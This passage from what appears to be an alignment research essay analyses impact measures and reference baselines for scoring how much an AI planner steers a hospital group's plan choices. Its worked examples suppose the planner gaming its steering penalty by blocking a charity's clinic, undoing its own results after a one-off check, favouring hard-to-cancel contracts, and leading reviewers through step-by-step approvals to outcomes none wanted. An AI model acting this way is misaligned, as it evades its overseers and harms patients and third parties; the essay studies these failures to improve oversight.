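An even draw changes only the last step. The planner still writes the plans and the reviewers still approve 20 of them, so the draw resembles the stepwise inaction baseline, with a random pick in place of a no-op. It also completes the task, since every plan in the draw passed review. It favours no plan over another, although its odds depend on how the plans are listed.

The idea of measuring a choice against chance is older than any of the impact measures. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure how strongly a mind, or any process that pushes towards a goal, has shaped a result. His method ranks all possible outcomes by how much the mind prefers them, finds the share that are at least as good as the one the mind achieved, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. An outcome in the top millionth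 scores about 20 bits. He suggested measuring plans the same way, by how improbably good a plan is compared with all possible plans.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restated this with an explicit default distribution, the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. A score of 2 bits then means that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing at least as well. If our planner prefers vendor A and is otherwise indifferent, its score against an even draw is also 2 bits.

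The two approaches agree here, but Yudkowsky's requires knowing what the planner prefers. He himself asked how anyone could know, if 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, that a mind didn't want exactly that string. His answer was to infer the preferences from some of the evidence, then check whether they predict the rest well enough to justify assuming a mind at all. Relative entropy doesn't need this step because it compares only probabilities. The drawback is that a planner that leans towards A through some accident of training gets the same score as one that is trying to help A.

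Neither approach specifies where the default should come from. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that finding the default distribution is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco takes little effort in Berkeley and a great deal in a desert, so the same taco represents different amounts of optimisation. Measuring the difference requires already knowing how likely tacos are in each place. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also leaves the question open. It defines an optimizer of zero power as one that leaves an initial distribution unchanged, but it takes that distribution as given.

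*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* rejects random action as a reference value for a different reason. An agent that acts at random will hardly affect anything in the building game Minecraft but might do enormous damage in another environment, so "as good as random" has no fixed meaning. Random picks from an approved set have less of this problem, because the reviewers have already removed the plans they could see were bad. The result still depends on what the set contains. If 15 of the 20 plans had used vendor A, the same planner with the same habit would score 0.42 bits instead of 2.

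Developers of language models already measure selection against a reference of this kind. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question and a scoring system keeps the one it rates highest. The reference is the model's ordinary output, a single answer with no selection. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit on the relative entropy between the two:

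log(n) − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm here is natural, so dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits, which gives 0.92 bits for n = 4. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) adds that the selected answer beats a single ordinary answer with probability n/(n + 1), or 80% for n = 4.

The limit depends only on n, whether the scoring system rewards accuracy, politeness or mentions of vendor A. It describes how much the selector could steer, and someone has to look at a particular outcome to learn how it did steer. Suppose the hospital's planner draws four plans at random, allowing repeats, and picks one with vendor A if there is one among them. It ends up with A 68% of the time, which is 0.60 bits of steering on the choice of vendor. This is below the limit of 0.92 bits because many of the draws tie when scored only on vendor. *BoNBoN Alignment*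 notes that the true figure is smaller than the limit for any discrete set of outputs, but that the gap is tiny for language models because each possible response is so unlikely.

Chance can also limit a choice. The post *how to safely use an optimizer* (2024) considers an untrusted but powerful system that can find outputs that meet some threshold. Its users accept an output only if it also falls in a subset they chose at random. This leaves the system with few options, and if harmful outputs are rare to begin with, the subset probably contains none. With k plans left, the planner's choice can differ from an even draw among them by at most log₂ k bits. In the hospital, though, a quarter of the 20 plans use A. If the managers kept four at random, at least one plan that uses A would remain 72% of the time, and the planner could still pick it.

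### A weaker planner, or the staff

In the same discussion under Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op. At each step, the impact measure would compare the agent's action with what that policy would have done. He thought this would help capture what normally happens, and that the agent could then be seen as improving on the weaker policy. This is still a stepwise baseline, but its default is an ordinary action instead of doing nothing.

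This carries over easily to plan selection. The managers give the same 20 plans to an older or smaller model and see how often it picks each one. Its picks are easy to collect, and the project still goes ahead because they come from the approved set.

The managers could also ask their own staff to choose from the planner's plans. This is the usable version of the inaction baseline, in which nobody ever turned the planner on. The only difference is that the planner still supplies the plans. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reports that Vanessa Kosoy proposed a similar baseline in 2021, measuring an agent that can hand any decision to a person against one that always does.

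Suppose the hospital's staff would pick vendor A half the time. Measured against their choices, the planner scores log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, which is half its score against the even draw. The total variation distance is 0.5.

But the staff may lean towards A, perhaps because several of them used its software in a previous job. If their picks are the reference, that leaning counts as zero steering. A planner that drew evenly from the 20 plans would then show 0.19 bits of steering away from A, although it favours no vendor. This reference might suit managers who want to know how the hospital's decisions have changed since the planner arrived, but it is the wrong one for judging whether the planner is neutral between vendors.

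Using a weaker planner as the baseline has the same drawback, though it may be harder to notice. Two models trained on similar text could both favor whichever vendor that text mentions most. If the weaker one picks A 90% of the time, the stronger one's choice of A counts as only 0.15 bits of steering. The managers would conclude that the stronger planner was barely steering, though they would have found only that the two planners steer alike.

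Differences in ability also complicate the comparison. A's plans might cut waiting times by more than the pass mark requires, and only the stronger planner might be able to tell. Its preference for A would then come from greater skill, but that preference would add to the measured steering just as a bias would. Yudkowsky noticed that people judge the intelligence of a solution against what they would have found obvious, so a solution far beyond a chimpanzee's ability can seem to show no intelligence. Similarly, if the staff are the reference, the planner gets almost no bits for a pick that nearly all of them would have made.

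### What the reviewers expected

Another candidate baseline, raised in an online discussion among researchers about impact measures, is what people expected the agent to do. The argument for it used driving as an example. Under stepwise inaction, the baseline is that other drivers suddenly stop controlling their cars. Every driver who stays awake then has a huge impact on you, because in the baseline there are crashes everywhere and you are stuck in a traffic jam. If the inaction starts earlier, so that the other drivers never leave home, the baseline is empty roads, and everyone has an impact on you by being in your way. If the baseline is that people drive as you expect them to, ordinary driving has almost no impact and a driver who falls asleep has a lot, which is how most people would describe it.

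This proposal doesn't match any of the three common baselines. Its reasoning is closest to comparing with the previous state, since people mostly expect things to carry on as they were. It was about what people mean by "impact", and its proposer did not claim that an agent penalized in this way would be safe.

For the hospital, the reference choice would be the reviewers' prediction of what the planner would pick. If they gave vendor A an 80% chance and the planner picks A, it scores 0.32 bits. After they have watched it pick A a few dozen times, they will expect A with near certainty and the score will fall to almost zero, though the records still go to A every time. This reference therefore measures how much the planner surprised its reviewers, which could help them spot a change in its behaviour but not a bias that everyone has got used to.

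Expectations are also hard to collect, and people may not have definite ones. This practical objection applies to impact measures too. Someone can be surprised by a colleague's behaviour and think a moment later that they should have expected it. The hospital's reviewers are in a worse position, because they never considered the vendor. If the managers asked them afterwards what they had expected, they would have to make up a number.

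### A default that moves with each round

Many projects need more than one choice. After the booking system, the hospital group might want plans for its operating theatres and then for its pharmacies, and the planner would pick from a new approved set each time. The managers have to decide whether each reference choice starts from the situation the planner's earlier picks created or from the one that would exist if those earlier picks had also been reference choices.

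If the default continues from the real situation, it is renewed at every round, as in the stepwise inaction baseline. An even draw, a weaker planner or the staff could make the reference pick within each round. *SafeLife 1.0* recommends comparing with inaction at the end of an episode where there is one, and mentions the stepwise baseline as an option for environments that continue, as they do for a planner on a permanent contract. But once A's booking system is running, plans that work with it will probably be cheaper and more likely to pass review. An even draw in the next round would then favour A too, and the planner's next pick of A would show fewer bits than its first.

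Vika's post describes a compromise for impact measures, in which the inaction baseline restarts only when the agent earns a reward for its task. The hospital's managers could likewise renew the default only when a project is delivered.

### One pick, several amounts of steering

For a planner that always picks vendor A, the candidates give the following results, using the 50%, 80% and 90% assumed above.

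| Reference choice | Closest impact baseline | Chance that A gets the records | Total variation | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | inaction | 0% | 1 | infinite |
| The world when the managers asked | starting state | 0% | 1 | infinite |
| Even draw, first round | stepwise inaction | 25% | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| Staff | inaction (planner never turned on) | 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Reviewers' expectation | none of the three | 80% | 0.2 | 0.32 bits |
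| Weaker planner | stepwise, with a policy in place of the no-op | 90% | 0.1 | 0.15 bits |

The planner behaves identically in every row, so its pick has no single amount of steering. Switching from one sensible reference to another can also change which of two planners steers more. Suppose a second planner always avoids vendor A. Against an even draw, the first planner shows 2 bits of steering and the second 0.42. Against the staff, both show exactly 1 bit. Against the weaker planner, the order reverses, with 0.15 bits for the first and 3.32 for the second. A manager who wanted to replace the planner that steers most would have to choose a reference first, and that choice would determine which planner to replace.

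## Would the planner block other people's changes or undo its own?

Suppose the hospital's managers pick a reference choice and tell the planner to keep its steering low, so it loses points for departing from the reference. In the gridworlds, penalties of this kind led agents to take a customer's sushi off the belt and to put a rescued vase back on it. Whether the planner would have a reason to block other people's changes or undo its own depends on what the managers compare and when. The scores below come from applying the definitions to invented plans.

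### Another organization's clinic

A charity intends to open a walk-in clinic near one of the group's hospitals, without the hospital group's involvement. Two of the 20 approved plans, Plan 3 and Plan 11, cut waiting times equally. Plan 3 doesn't affect the charity, but Plan 11 involves renting the only building in town suitable for the clinic and using it to store equipment, so the clinic can't open. The reviewers' checklist doesn't cover buildings.

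If the managers measure steering as distance from the world at the time of their request, the clinic counts against plan 3, because there was no clinic then. Suppose each plan changes the hospitals' own arrangements by 0.3 and a new clinic counts for 0.2. Plan 3 then scores 0.5, and plan 11, which blocks the clinic, scores 0.3. The planner gives up nothing by choosing plan 11, so it does so however little weight the managers give to steering.

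Unlike the gridworld agent, the planner can pick only plans that the reviewers have passed. A reviewer who wondered why the hospital needed that building might have failed plan 11. But the planner also writes the plans, and a lease for storage space looks routine.

The fault disappears if the managers compare each plan with a reference plan carried out in the same world. Say the staff would have picked plan 8, which leaves the building alone. The charity opens its clinic under plan 8 too, so the clinic is no longer a difference between plan 3 and the reference. If plans 3 and 11 each differ from plan 8 by 0.1 in other respects, plan 3 scores 0.1 and plan 11 scores 0.3.

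The formal definition of interference from Krakovna and colleagues leads to the same answer. No plan can score better than plan 8, the default, because plan 8's distance from itself is zero and no distance is negative.

The planner can again have a reason to interfere when the clinic's opening depends on chance. Suppose the charity needs a grant that it has a 30% chance of winning, and count a clinic as 1. If the managers average the reference over both possibilities, it contains 0.3 of a clinic, while the real world will contain one clinic or none. A plan that leaves the charity alone ends up 0.7 away from the reference if the grant arrives and 0.3 away if it doesn't, which averages 0.42. A plan that blocks the clinic is always 0.3 away, so the planner does better by blocking it. With a 70% chance of a grant, the planner would do better by making sure that the clinic opened.

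Once the managers know that the grant arrived, they can ask what plan 8 would have led to with the grant in place. If the planner's pick had no influence on the grant, this approximates the comparison that Krakovna and colleagues wanted, which holds chance fixed.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discussed another suggestion, from Armstrong and Levinstein, to compare probabilities on both sides. The clinic has a 30% chance of opening under plan 8, 30% under plan 3 and none under plan 11, so plan 3 scores 0 and plan 11 scores 0.3. They knew of no impact measure that had put this into practice, though the total variation distance used for the hospital's vendors already works this way. But comparing probabilities can miss a plan's effects. If the grant had a 50% chance of arriving, a plan that blocked the clinic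 whenever it arrived and paid for one whenever it didn't would leave the clinic's probability at 50% and score zero, despite reversing the outcome every time.

All of this assumes the managers know what would have happened under plan 8. But the hospital can carry out only one plan, so the reference world is always an estimate. If whoever makes the estimate has never heard of the charity, the estimate will leave out its clinic, and plan 3 will again lose points for letting the clinic open.

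### Reactions to the plan

People also respond to whatever plan the hospital carries out. Suppose plan 5 publishes the free appointments at every hospital. Family doctors start sending patients wherever there is room, and a neighbouring health service copies the idea. Plan 6 uses the same booking system but keeps the free appointments internal, so nobody outside reacts. Each plan differs from plan 8 by 0.1 in what the hospitals do. None of the outside activity would have happened under plan 8, so all of it counts towards plan 5's steering. If it amounts to 0.3, plan 5 scores 0.4 and plan 6 scores 0.1, so the planner picks the plan that doesn't publish the appointments.

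In online discussions of impact measures, researchers called an agent "clingy" if it stops other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. They noted that the inaction baseline excludes what other people would have done anyway, but counts their reactions to the agent as part of its impact. One participant imagined an AI that develops a cure for cancer and then keeps it secret, because people curing one another would be a side effect. *Low impact*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, has a more extreme case, in which the AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted.

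The hospital's planner has fewer ways to block other people's changes than an agent that keeps acting. After it picks a plan, a separate system carries the plan out, so the planner can't step in when family doctors change their habits. But it can still choose a plan that people will react to very little, or one that restricts them from the start, for example through a contract that bars other software from reading the appointments.

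The researchers disagreed about how bad this kind of advance caution is. One thought that an agent should prefer actions that cause less upheaval once people respond to them. Another worried that the surest way to reduce people's reactions is to constrain people as much as possible beforehand. I think both are right about plans 5 and 6. The plan that causes less upheaval is often the considerate one, but here it withholds something useful.

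Leaving reactions out of the score creates the opposite problem, because a planner could then cause effects through other people without those effects counting. A plan might include publishing a ranking of surgeons that drives several of them to resign and join a private clinic. The resignations wouldn't count, since the surgeons made their own decisions. The researchers found no way to separate such influence from an ordinary reaction without judging which influences are acceptable.

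That is a serious obstacle for an impact measure, which is supposed to work without such judgements. It is less serious for the hospital, where reviewers judge plans anyway. They could list the reactions they would welcome, such as doctors using the free appointments, and leave those out of the score. But the planner would still lose points for any good reaction the reviewers didn't think to list.

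### Results that last until the check

The reviewers want the average wait to be eight weeks shorter, and they check this once, three months after the plan starts. Plan 8, the staff's choice, would run evening sessions at the existing hospitals. Suppose the planner is instead considering a plan to open a day-surgery unit across town and move half of all routine operations there. Either plan would cut the wait by eight weeks.

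The managers measure steering by where patients have their operations, since the review already covers waiting times. Half the operations are in a different place, so the distance from the reference is 0.5 each month, or 6 over 12 months. Another approved plan is identical until month 3 and then closes the unit, perhaps with the unit described as a pilot. The operations return to the existing hospitals, as in the reference, so this plan scores only 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. A planner told to keep steering low prefers this plan, even though the waiting lists grow again because it has no evening sessions.

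This has the same structure as the vase case, because the planner gets its approval once while the steering score keeps growing.

Lindner and colleagues explain why this mistake happens. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. They often don't reward the purpose of the task, which is an unbroken vase, because nobody can attach a reward to every consequence. The check at month 3 is also only a sign of completion, and the managers want patients to go on getting treatment sooner.

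A reference plan does offer some protection that the inaction baseline lacked. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, whereas plan 8 keeps waiting times short, so letting them grow is a departure from plan 8 if the managers count longer waits. If they count longer waits as w a month, the plan that closes the unit scores 1.5 + 9w, and the two plans tie at w = 0.5. The protection therefore works only if the lost benefit counts for at least as much as the change that produced it.

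With "no plan" as the reference, counting waiting times would make matters worse. Shorter waits would count as a departure from that reference, and the planner could reduce that departure by letting the waiting lists grow. Arbital describes a similar case, in which an AI cures cancer and then takes other actions to keep the world's death rate where it was.

The single check can also distort a reference that comes from the approved set. Suppose 15 of the 20 approved plans rely on overtime that ends after month 3. If each plan is equally likely to be drawn, the probability that waits are still short in month 4 is 0.25. A plan with lasting results is then 0.75 away from the reference every month, and a plan whose results lapse is 0.25 away. Over the remaining nine months, these distances add up to 6.75 and 2.25, so the planner again favours results that lapse.

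Naiff and Goel considered a similar arrangement, in which an agent chooses a whole policy for a fixed number of steps instead of one action at a time. They pointed out that this amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when the period does. The agent therefore has a reason to offset its own effects within the period, and the measure misses delayed effects that appear after the period ends. A 12-month plan is a policy of this kind.

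They weren't very worried about offsetting over short periods, since people often want an agent to clean up a temporary disruption. They worried more about reversing old changes, because other people may have made decisions that rely on those changes. If the day-surgery unit closes after three months, some patients need new appointments, but by three years nurses may have moved house to work there.

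Late reversals become more likely when the planner picks repeatedly. Suppose it opens the unit in the first round and keeps it open. Six months later the managers ask for plans to improve the operating theatres, and one of the approved plans moves all surgery back to the main hospitals. If the managers compare the real situation with the one that two reference picks would have produced, leaving the unit open scores 6 over the year and closing it halfway scores 3, so the planner has a reason to pick the theatre plan that cancels its earlier work. Reviewers would find this harder to notice than a closure written into the first plan, because each plan can look sensible by itself.

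### Scoring the pick instead of what follows

Offsetting helps the planner only when a later change can lower the score. If the managers score the pick once, by checking whether it opens a new unit and how often the reference choice would have done so, nothing that happens afterwards changes the result. Later events don't change the first-round measurements for vendor A either. A planner that always picks A is 0.75 away from an even draw even if the hospital later cancels the contract.

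Here are the scores for the day-surgery unit under several rules:

| What the managers score | Unit stays open | Unit closes after month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference, added up every month | 6 | 1.5 |
| Distance from the reference in month 12 only | 0.5 | 0 |
| The decision to open a unit, once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each change, against leaving things as they stand | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the last rule, closing the unit is a new change and adds another 0.5. The stepwise inaction baseline works this way, and the same logic applies across rounds if the managers recompute the reference from the real situation each time. The second rule can arise by accident. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty on the change in distance from one step to the next. Moving away from the baseline adds to the penalty and moving back subtracts from it, so over a whole run only the final distance matters, even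 though the penalty is calculated at every step.

A designer can prevent such refunds. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes that an agent pay a toll before any action with outside effects, such as sending an email or making a payment. The toll is the estimated risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default, which for an email might be saving a draft. A contract fixes the default in advance, so the agent's operator can't choose a convenient one after seeing the toll. If the action is less risky than the default, the toll is zero instead of negative, so the agent can't earn back an earlier toll by undoing what it did. The working paper is theoretical and concerns insurance, so it offers a parallel to plan selection but no evidence about it.

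### Closing the door

A rule that removes every reason to offset also removes some good ones, such as an agent's reason to close the door when it leaves a house for the store. Vika proposes telling the two kinds of offsetting apart by asking whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opened the door only to get out, and the task doesn't require letting in wind or strangers, so the agent should close the door. Taking the vase off the belt was the task, so the agent shouldn't reverse it.

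To install a new booking system at the hospital, a plan might give the vendor's engineers access to every patient record, which they need for three months. Suppose this access adds 0.5 to the plan's score for each month it stays open. A plan that withdraws it after month 3 scores 1.5 over the year, and a plan that never withdraws it scores 6. These are the same scores as for the day-surgery unit, but here the better plan has the lower score.

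Adding up the monthly distances therefore rewards the withdrawal that the managers want, but also the closure that they don't want. A single score that covers only the decision to grant access rewards neither. The planner then has no reason to prefer the plan that withdraws access, so the reviewers have to make withdrawal a condition of approval.

### Credit for every month the task stays done

Krakovna proposes allowing offsetting and changing the task reward. In the vase environment, the agent would earn 1 at every step while the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. If the agent then put the vase back and let it break, it would lose the later rewards. She argues that this is reasonable to ask of designers because they should be able to describe what they want an agent to achieve, even though they can't list everything it should avoid.

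In the hospital example, suppose the planner receives a credit c for each month of short waits and loses β for each unit of steering. Keeping the hospital unit open for a year scores 12c − 6β, and closing it after month 3 scores 3c − 1.5β. Keeping it open scores higher whenever c is more than half of β, which is when the credit for a month of short waits exceeds the penalty for the steering that produces it.

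The same rule preserves the good kind of offsetting. Waits stay short after the engineers lose their access, so withdrawing that access earns 12c − 1.5β, while leaving it open earns 12c − 6β.

In return, the reviewers have more to do. They have to define what counts as a short wait and keep measuring it for as long as the managers score steering, rather than approve a plan, check it at month 3 and move on. They also have to set c without knowing how much steering a good plan will need.

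Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the remedy. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make an agent ignore other side effects. With β at 1, the credit for the day-surgery unit has to be above 0.5. If the managers set it at 2 to be safe, the planner would accept up to 1.5 units of further steering a month to keep waits short. That much steering could do a good deal of harm, such as by moving difficult cases to distant hospitals.

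They also point out that some tasks have no state that counts as done, since an agent may collect rewards throughout its work. Reviewers could check each month whether waits had become shorter, but the job of running an emergency department is never finished. They would have to invent a standard for completion, which would give the planner a reason to do little beyond meeting it.

The remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A planner might similarly prefer plans that are hard to cancel, such as a contract with a long notice period. The strength of this preference depends on the terms of the credit. If the planner keeps earning credit for short waits after the managers switch it off, it loses nothing by being off. But it still loses credit if they cancel the plan and waits grow, so it would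 still prefer contracts with long notice periods.

Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and needed a new baseline. Their objections matter less when people review every plan, because a reviewer can reject a long notice period or a plan that moves difficult cases away. But review helps only with problems that the reviewers notice, and a planner under this scheme gains by finding problems they overlook.

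### Which effects belong to the task?

Their own proposal builds the distinction between good and bad offsetting into the baseline. It requires a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The designers find the state that represents a completed task and follow the arrows from it to its "children", the states that are consequences of the task. The agent must not offset these consequences, but it may offset anything else.

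In the hospital's graph, the completed task is cutting the average wait by eight weeks. One arrow might lead from there to patients getting treatment sooner. Closing the day-surgery unit would reverse that effect, so the rule forbids it. The engineers' access to the records helped shorten the wait but doesn't result from the shorter wait, so the plan may withdraw that access.

The proposal gives the right answer in both cases, but it needs someone to draw the graph. The reviewers left the vendor, the building and the location of surgery off their checklist, and would probably leave some of them off the graph too. The planner may know more than the reviewers about how a hospital works, but if it draws the graph, it decides which of its own effects it may undo. Lindner and colleagues also limited the proposal to tasks with a clear goal state and left other tasks as an open problem.

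A deeper difficulty is that the AI shouldn't protect every consequence of its task. Arbital discusses an AI that has to paint all cars pink. The AI shouldn't try to stop people from noticing that their cars are pink. But if the designers exempt everything that follows from the painted cars from the impact measure, the AI could use paint made of tiny self-copying machines. Separating the acceptable consequences from the bad ones would require the value judgements that impact measures were meant to avoid.

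Arbital suggests a distinction that doesn't depend on value, between effects shared by most ways of doing a task and effects shared by few. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice it, while very few lead to self-copying machines. This is easy to try on an approved set, which contains many ways of doing the same task. If 18 of the hospital's 20 plans would encourage patients who had given up on treatment to come forward, that effect looks like a consequence of shorter waits. If only one plan would put half the region's surgery in a new building, that effect is a consequence of the particular plan. An even draw makes the same distinction automatically, because a plan that encouraged those patients would be only 0.1 away from the reference, while one that discouraged them would be 0.9 away.

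But typical consequences aren't always welcome. Arbital's counterexample is an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant. The owners would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if most ways of doing so release some. Similarly, if 18 of the 20 plans raised infection rates a little, the even draw would count 0.9 of steering against a plan that avoided the increase.

If the distinction does depend on values, Arbital suggests using the measure to decide what to ask people about. The measure would be used to list the largest effects for the operators, who could say which ones they accept. The hospital's reviewers could get a list of the largest differences between the planner's pick and the reference, including anything the plan would later reverse, with dates. They would see both the closure of the unit and the withdrawal of the engineers' access, and could approve one without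 the other. They would need an accurate forecast of both. If the planner lost points for every effect they rejected, it would also have a reason to influence their answers.

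## What is missed when each choice is judged on its own?

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. If the hospital's managers score each change against leaving things as they are, the planner also has no reason to close the day-surgery unit. Both rules start every comparison from the present situation, so the default contains everything the agent did earlier, including any harm it set in motion that hasn't happened yet.

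### Running the red light

Vika illustrates the fault with a car. An agent earns a reward for driving to the end of a straight road. After it accelerates, the car keeps a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. To prevent this, the agent has to brake and then accelerate again.

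Suppose the agent uses inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if it did nothing more. When it first accelerates, the rollout includes the collision, so the impact measure penalizes the agent for the pedestrian's death at that moment. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent brakes later. By the time it reaches the light, the default is that the car drives on, so driving on adds no penalty and braking counts as a change.

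Suppose the penalty is 1 for the death and 0.1 for each change in the car's motion. An agent that runs the light gets a penalty of 1.1, all of it for accelerating. An agent that stops gets the same 1.1 for accelerating, plus 0.1 for braking and 0.1 for setting off again, for a total of 1.3. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the total for stopping is 2.3, because the pedestrian's survival is also a departure from a default in which the pedestrian dies.

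The inaction baseline is a world where the car never set off. The pedestrian is alive in that world, so the agent has a reason to brake. Braking undoes the agent's own acceleration, which is the kind of offsetting people want, like closing the door on the way to the store.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong took the example as a sign that impact measures need to take meaning into account, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Vika replied that the deviation measure is supposed to distinguish the two, and that her example is about something else. Giving the death a higher weight supports her point. If the death counts as 100 instead of 1, and the measure counts only losses, the penalty for accelerating is 100.1, but the penalty for stopping is still 0.2 higher than the penalty for running the light. A weight that high might keep the agent from driving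 at all, but it wouldn't make the agent brake once the car was moving.

The inaction baseline gives the right answer partly because the car starts out parked. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, the car could also crash if the agent never acts.

### Four contracts in a row

A hospital group that keeps asking the same planner for plans can end up in a similar position. Suppose winning a contract helps more of vendor A's plans pass the next review. A's plans make up 25% of the approved set at first, 40% after the planner has picked A once, 60% after two picks and 80% after three. The planner picks A every time, and the managers compare each pick with a uniform random draw from that round's approved set.

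The steering in each round is the base-2 logarithm of one over A's share. It is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits, in the first round, then 1.32, 0.74 and 0.32 bits. By the fourth round the planner hardly seems to steer, although it is doing exactly what it did in the first. Choosing a competitor's plan would now count as log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits, of steering. If the planner loses points for steering, it has a reason to stay with A, much as the agent in the car has a reason to drive on.

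To find out what the fourth reading leaves out, imagine that every round had been an even draw from the start. A's share in round 4 would then depend on how many of the first three draws had gone to A. The chance that none did is 0.75³, or 0.422. The chance that all three did is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.06. Exactly one A pick can happen in three ways, depending on the round:

- round 1: 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.090
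- round 2: 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.1125
- round 3: 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1406

These add up to 0.343, which leaves 0.175 for exactly two. Multiplying each probability by A's share in that case gives the chance that A wins the fourth draw:

| A picks in rounds 1 to 3 | Probability | A's share in round 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.422 | 25% | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.343 | 40% | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 60% | 0.105 |
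| 3 | 0.060 | 80% | 0.048 |

The products sum to 0.396 (before rounding), and log₂(1/0.396) is 1.34 bits. Measured against this history, the fourth pick of A shows about four times the 0.32 bits of steering that the managers recorded. A competitor's plan would show only 0.73 bits, so the ranking of the two options reverses.

Each of the managers' four readings is still correct for its own round, and together they add up to 4.38 bits. The chance that four even draws in a row all go to A is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.048, and log₂(1/0.048) is also 4.38 bits, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So the managers lose nothing by taking a reading each round, provided they add the readings up. They miss the total if they only check each round against its own limit. A limit of 2 bits a round would allow all four picks, but a limit of 4 bits on the running total would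 stop the planner in round 3.

Language-model developers routinely add up stepwise readings of this kind. When they train a model on human feedback, they usually penalize it for moving away from a reference version of itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they divide this penalty among tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. Each token's share is a weight, β, times the difference between the log-probabilities that the model in training and the reference assign to that token, given the text so far. Like the hospital's readings, each share is calculated with the earlier choices treated as settled. But the model is penalized for the sum of the shares, so it can't avoid the penalty for a large departure by splitting it into small ones.

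Adding up the readings works less well with total variation, the measure that suited managers who wanted to count extra contracts. The four readings are 0.75, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to an apparent gain of 1.95 contracts for A. Under even draws from the start, A could have expected 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.34 + 0.40, or about 1.27 contracts. The planner gave it four, which is 2.73 more. The sum misses 0.78 of that gain because the planner's earlier picks improved A's odds in later rounds, and each new reading includes those improved odds in its baseline.

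### Approval at every step

A result in political economy gives some reason to doubt that reviewers would notice if things were going somewhere they disliked, even though they approve plans in every round. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, modelled a legislature in which one person, the agenda setter, makes all the proposals. In each round the members vote between her proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. The policy that wins the last vote takes effect.

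Their example has four policies. The setter likes w best, then x, then y, and likes z least, and z is the default at the start. These rankings for three voters fit the example:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The legislature starts with policy z. The setter proposes y, which beats z by two votes to one, then x, which beats y by the same margin, and finally w, which beats x by the same margin. The legislature ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z.

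Earlier research had shown that voters who look only one vote ahead would approve this sequence. Ali and colleagues found that voters who foresee the whole sequence approve it too. In the first round, they know that passing y will lead to w and that rejecting it will lead to x. Two of the three prefer w to x, so they pass y.

More generally, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer to it. That condition is easy to meet, and any decision meets it if she can attach payments to her proposals. Three rounds are then enough under majority rule.

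In the model, legislators vote on whether each plan beats the current arrangements, but the hospital's reviewers hold each plan to a pass mark. Keeping the pass mark the same in every round gives some protection, because every plan has to meet it. The protection weakens if reviewers pass anything that improves on what the hospital has now, especially when they disagree about what counts as an improvement. A planner could then lead them through a series of approvals to arrangements that none of them would have approved at the start.

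The same literature suggests a safeguard, which is to make the setter announce all her proposals in advance. If she does and the voters look ahead, the best she can get in the example is x. For the hospital, this would mean asking the planner to present its plans for all four contracts together. Other economists found that a setter has much less power when members can reopen the question indefinitely, so a fixed deadline can work in her favour.

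### Restarting the comparison

Vika proposed a compromise in which the inaction baseline restarts only when the agent earns a task reward. Here the reward comes at the end of the road, so the baseline is a parked car for the whole journey, and the agent brakes at the light.

This works only if rewards are rare and mark finished tasks. Suppose the designers also gave the agent a small reward for every 100 metres, to help it learn. The baseline would restart while the car was moving, and the agent would again have a reason to run the light. Vika adds that the agent still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end, to catch effects that haven't happened yet.

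For the hospital, everything depends on what the managers call a finished task. If each contract is a project of its own, the baseline restarts every round and the readings are the same as before. If a project covers two contracts, the baseline restarts after round 2:

| Round | A's share | Restart every round | Restart after round 2 | No restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
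| 2 | 40% | 1.32 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.34 |

The 0.47 comes from imagining an even draw in round 3 as well. A would have won it with probability 0.6, so the chance of A in round 4 is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.72.

The last column measures the fourth pick best, but it is the hardest to fill in. By round 4 the managers would need to know which plans would have passed if a competitor had been running the booking system all along, and nobody wrote or reviewed those plans. The example assumes the four percentages, but a real hospital would have to estimate them, with more guesswork in each round.

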